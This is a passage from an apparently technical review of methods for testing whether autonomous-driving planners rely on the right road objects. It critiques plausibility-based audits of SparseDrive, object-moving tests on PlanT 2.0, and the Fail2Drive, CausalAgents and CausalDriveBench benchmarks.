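The van and the traffic light stand still outside the lane, so path overlap and urgency are both zero. The same is true of the pedestrian at the kerb, and a higher class weight doesn't help because it is multiplied by zero. The pedestrian in the lane loses protection because the detector has low confidence, although uncertainty about a person ahead is a reason to slow down.

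Such mistakes could be dangerous in a repair. In one generated scene, hiding three objects beside the road lengthened the plan from 23.0 m to 35.9 m. Guo and colleagues count the extra 12.9 m as a correction, which is right in a scene where nothing can step out from behind an object. On a street with a parked van, the same change could remove the caution a good driver shows.

A tester can keep the plausibility score and add rules for the cases it misses. Traffic lights and signs need a rule based on whether they apply to the tested vehicle's lane. For a van, the tester could insert a hypothetical child behind it, as Pham Cong and colleagues do in their blind-spot test, and count the van as relevant if the tested vehicle would have to slow down in case the child stepped out.

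### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a real trained planner, on 81 nuScenes frames, or about two scenes' worth. They removed 4,016 detected road users one at a time and recorded the relative change in the plan. The audit covered only road users, so it excluded traffic lights.

| Road users | Relative plan change |
|---|---|
| Relevant (plausibility of at least 0.6), average | 0.046 |
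| Irrelevant (plausibility below 0.2), average | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant road user in each frame, average | 0.048 |

The first two rows give the influence ratio of 9.5. This ratio is encouraging, but it does not test the measure against known answers, because the plausibility score decides which road users count as relevant. If SparseDrive slowed for a van that might hide a child, that response would lower the ratio.

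The claim that an irrelevant road user can matter as much as a relevant one is based on the last row, which is a maximum, whereas the first row is an average. If influence followed an exponential distribution, chance alone would make this maximum about four times the average for irrelevant road users. It is about ten times that average, so some irrelevant road users do seem to have unusually large influence. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant road user with the most influential relevant one in the same frame.

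The audit score also has a problem on real frames because it divides each plan shift by the largest one in the frame. Only 64 road users counted as relevant, so at least 17 of the 81 frames had none. In such a frame, the road user that shifts the plan most has an influence of 1, even if the shift is only a centimetre, and the method flags it if its plausibility is below 0.5. In another frame, a parked car might shift the plan by 0.4 m and the car ahead by 1 m. The parked car's influence is then 0.4, so the method doesn't flag it, although it shifted the plan 40 times as far as the road user in the first frame. Dividing by a noise floor instead would avoid this.

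Hiding the flagged road users raised SparseDrive's stability only from 0.887 to 0.896. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because it comes from the test that selects targets by plausibility.

The average planning error rose only from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that planning error does not reflect a change in reliance. The evidence is weak because they also report that the repair barely moved the plan, so the error could not have changed much.

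### Moving objects instead of removing them

Removing an object from the scene shows whether the planner depends on it, but not whether it does so for the right reason. To find out, the tester can move the object to a place where it shouldn't affect the plan. The correct result is then known in advance, so the test doesn't need a plausibility score.

Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with roadworks and PlanT 2.0. They also moved and turned the ego vehicle while leaving the obstacle in place.

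| Change | Correct plan | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane | Stay in lane | Swerves as if they were in its own lane |
| Roadworks moved to the right, beside the lane | Stay in lane | Changes its path to avoid them |
| Cones removed, warning sign still in the lane | Go around the sign | Ignores the sign |
| Vehicle moved closer to the roadworks | Steer more sharply | Steers as before and hits the obstacle |
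| Vehicle turned 10° to 15°, with traffic oncoming | Wait | Speeds up to normal driving |

The first three edits are consistent with a planner that responds to cones wherever they stand. The last edit shows that the planner also treats its vehicle's angle as a sign that the road is clear. The rule-based expert it imitates turns out only when there is a gap, so every turned vehicle in the training data had room to pass.

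The audit score would catch only the faults in which the planner relies on something it shouldn't, and would miss those in which it fails to rely on a hazard. It would flag the swerve, because roadworks in the opposite lane are clear of the vehicle's path. It would flag nothing when the planner ignores the sign, because an object that doesn't affect the plan has an influence of zero.

These edits are handmade examples, and PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions, so the edits don't show how often such faults occur or whether camera-based models share them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) examined both questions in closed loop, using 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an altered version of it. A rule-based expert adapted to these situations succeeded on 95.3% of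 the altered routes, so the routes are solvable.

Each model's score is the harmonic mean of its driving score and success rate. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed from the roadworks but the large warning sign was left in place. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, depended instead on the main warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when that sign was missing. SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 76 to 56.

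The altered routes include objects a model should ignore and hazards it should react to. The figures below are averages for the four strongest models.

| What the altered route requires | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Ignoring objects that do not block the way | Small |
| Slowing or stopping for unfamiliar objects | −7.2% |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |

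The researchers conclude that ignoring irrelevant objects is easier than producing a new reaction. Part of the difference may come from the score, which penalises a needless swerve only if it leads to an infraction. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre for roadworks in the next lane and for a mailbox on the centre line. Both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower around irrelevant objects, but their scores stayed high. Plan shift would have recorded these reactions.

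### Labels from human judgement

For recorded drives, testers can't write the planner's rules or move real objects, so some ask people which road users matter. Roelofs and colleagues did this in 2022 for *CausalAgents*. They told labellers to mark doubtful cases, and counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it.

This rule suits a test of whether a model ignores what it should, because the unmarked road users are very likely to be irrelevant. It is less suited to testing whether a model responds to what it should, because 24% of the relevant road users were marked by only one of the five labellers, and a model that ignores some of these may be driving correctly. The second test should use only the road users that all five marked.

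*CausalAgents* defines an irrelevant road user as one whose deletion would not change the driver's path. Like any test that removes one object at a time, this definition misses redundant objects, such as two pedestrians who each block the road. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the CausalAgents benchmark for labelling road users individually but deleting them in groups, since a group can matter even if none of its members does alone. A model that responded correctly to the group's removal would then appear unstable.

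An irrelevant road user can also carry useful information. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the unmarked road users, some forecasts broke the rules of the road. One explanation they offer is that the models had used other vehicles to infer the drivable area. Relying on other vehicles in this way is a weakness in models that have a map, as these did, but it could be sensible in a model without one.

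Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, use finer labels for objects in nuScenes scenes:

- An **active** object affects the vehicle now. Without it in the last two seconds, the vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading would be different. A green light is an example.
- A **dormant** object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second through a single action of its own, such as a pedestrian stepping out.
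- A **distractor** is visible but neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked at the side.

These labels cover two of the cases the plausibility score gets wrong, the traffic light and the pedestrian about to leave the kerb. A parked van that may hide a child would still usually be labelled a distractor, because the van itself isn't going to do anything. The exception is when the driver was already steering to give it more room.

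A language model drafted the labels and people corrected them, changing 46% of the 3,189 drafts. Chembu and colleagues had two people label 50 samples independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the two labelers scored 0.91 for distractors and 0.87 for active objects, but only 0.63 for dormant ones. The labels are therefore least certain for dormant objects, which call for caution before anything has happened.

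The benchmark uses these labels to test whether models understand a scene, with 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths for altered situations. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to planning error (correlation −0.1).

When the situation changed, many models planned the same path as before. Orion did so in 98.7% of cases and SimLingo in 80.4%. Others changed their plans far too much. WiseAD did best, changing its plan suitably in 48.7% of cases.

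These results provide little evidence about reliance on objects, because the researchers described each change in words without changing the images. A model that reads that the light is red but sees a green one has a good reason to keep its plan. The reference paths also cover only changes that should alter the driving, so no case tests whether a model changes its plan when it shouldn't. Testers could make better use of the labels by removing the objects from the images and checking whether a measure gives higher values for active objects than for distractors.

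### Response and stillness

A good measure has to capture whether a planner responds when a hazard requires it and keeps its plan unchanged when nothing requires a response. Yang and colleagues measure these properties as hazard sensitivity and specificity.

A small set of planted planners can show whether a measure captures both. Suppose there is no noise and there are two scenes, one with a pedestrian in the lane and one with a mailbox beside the road. A planner that reacts to an object stops 2 m earlier than it would without that object, and stopping for the pedestrian leaves a clearance of 2 m instead of zero.

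| What the planner brakes for | Average plan shift | Objects flagged by the audit score | Clearance gain, pedestrian | Plan shift, mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only | 1 m | 0 | 2 m | 0 m |
| Pedestrians and mailboxes | 2 m | 1 | 2 m | 2 m |
| Mailboxes only | 1 m | 1 | 0 m | 2 m |
| Nothing | 0 m | 0 | 0 m | 0 m |

The average plan shift is the same for the planner that brakes only for pedestrians and the one that brakes only for mailboxes. The audit score flags nothing for either the best planner or the planner that ignores everything. Each planner has a different combination of results in the last two columns.

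The two scenes need different outcomes, because clearance to the pedestrian cannot reveal needless braking for a mailbox.
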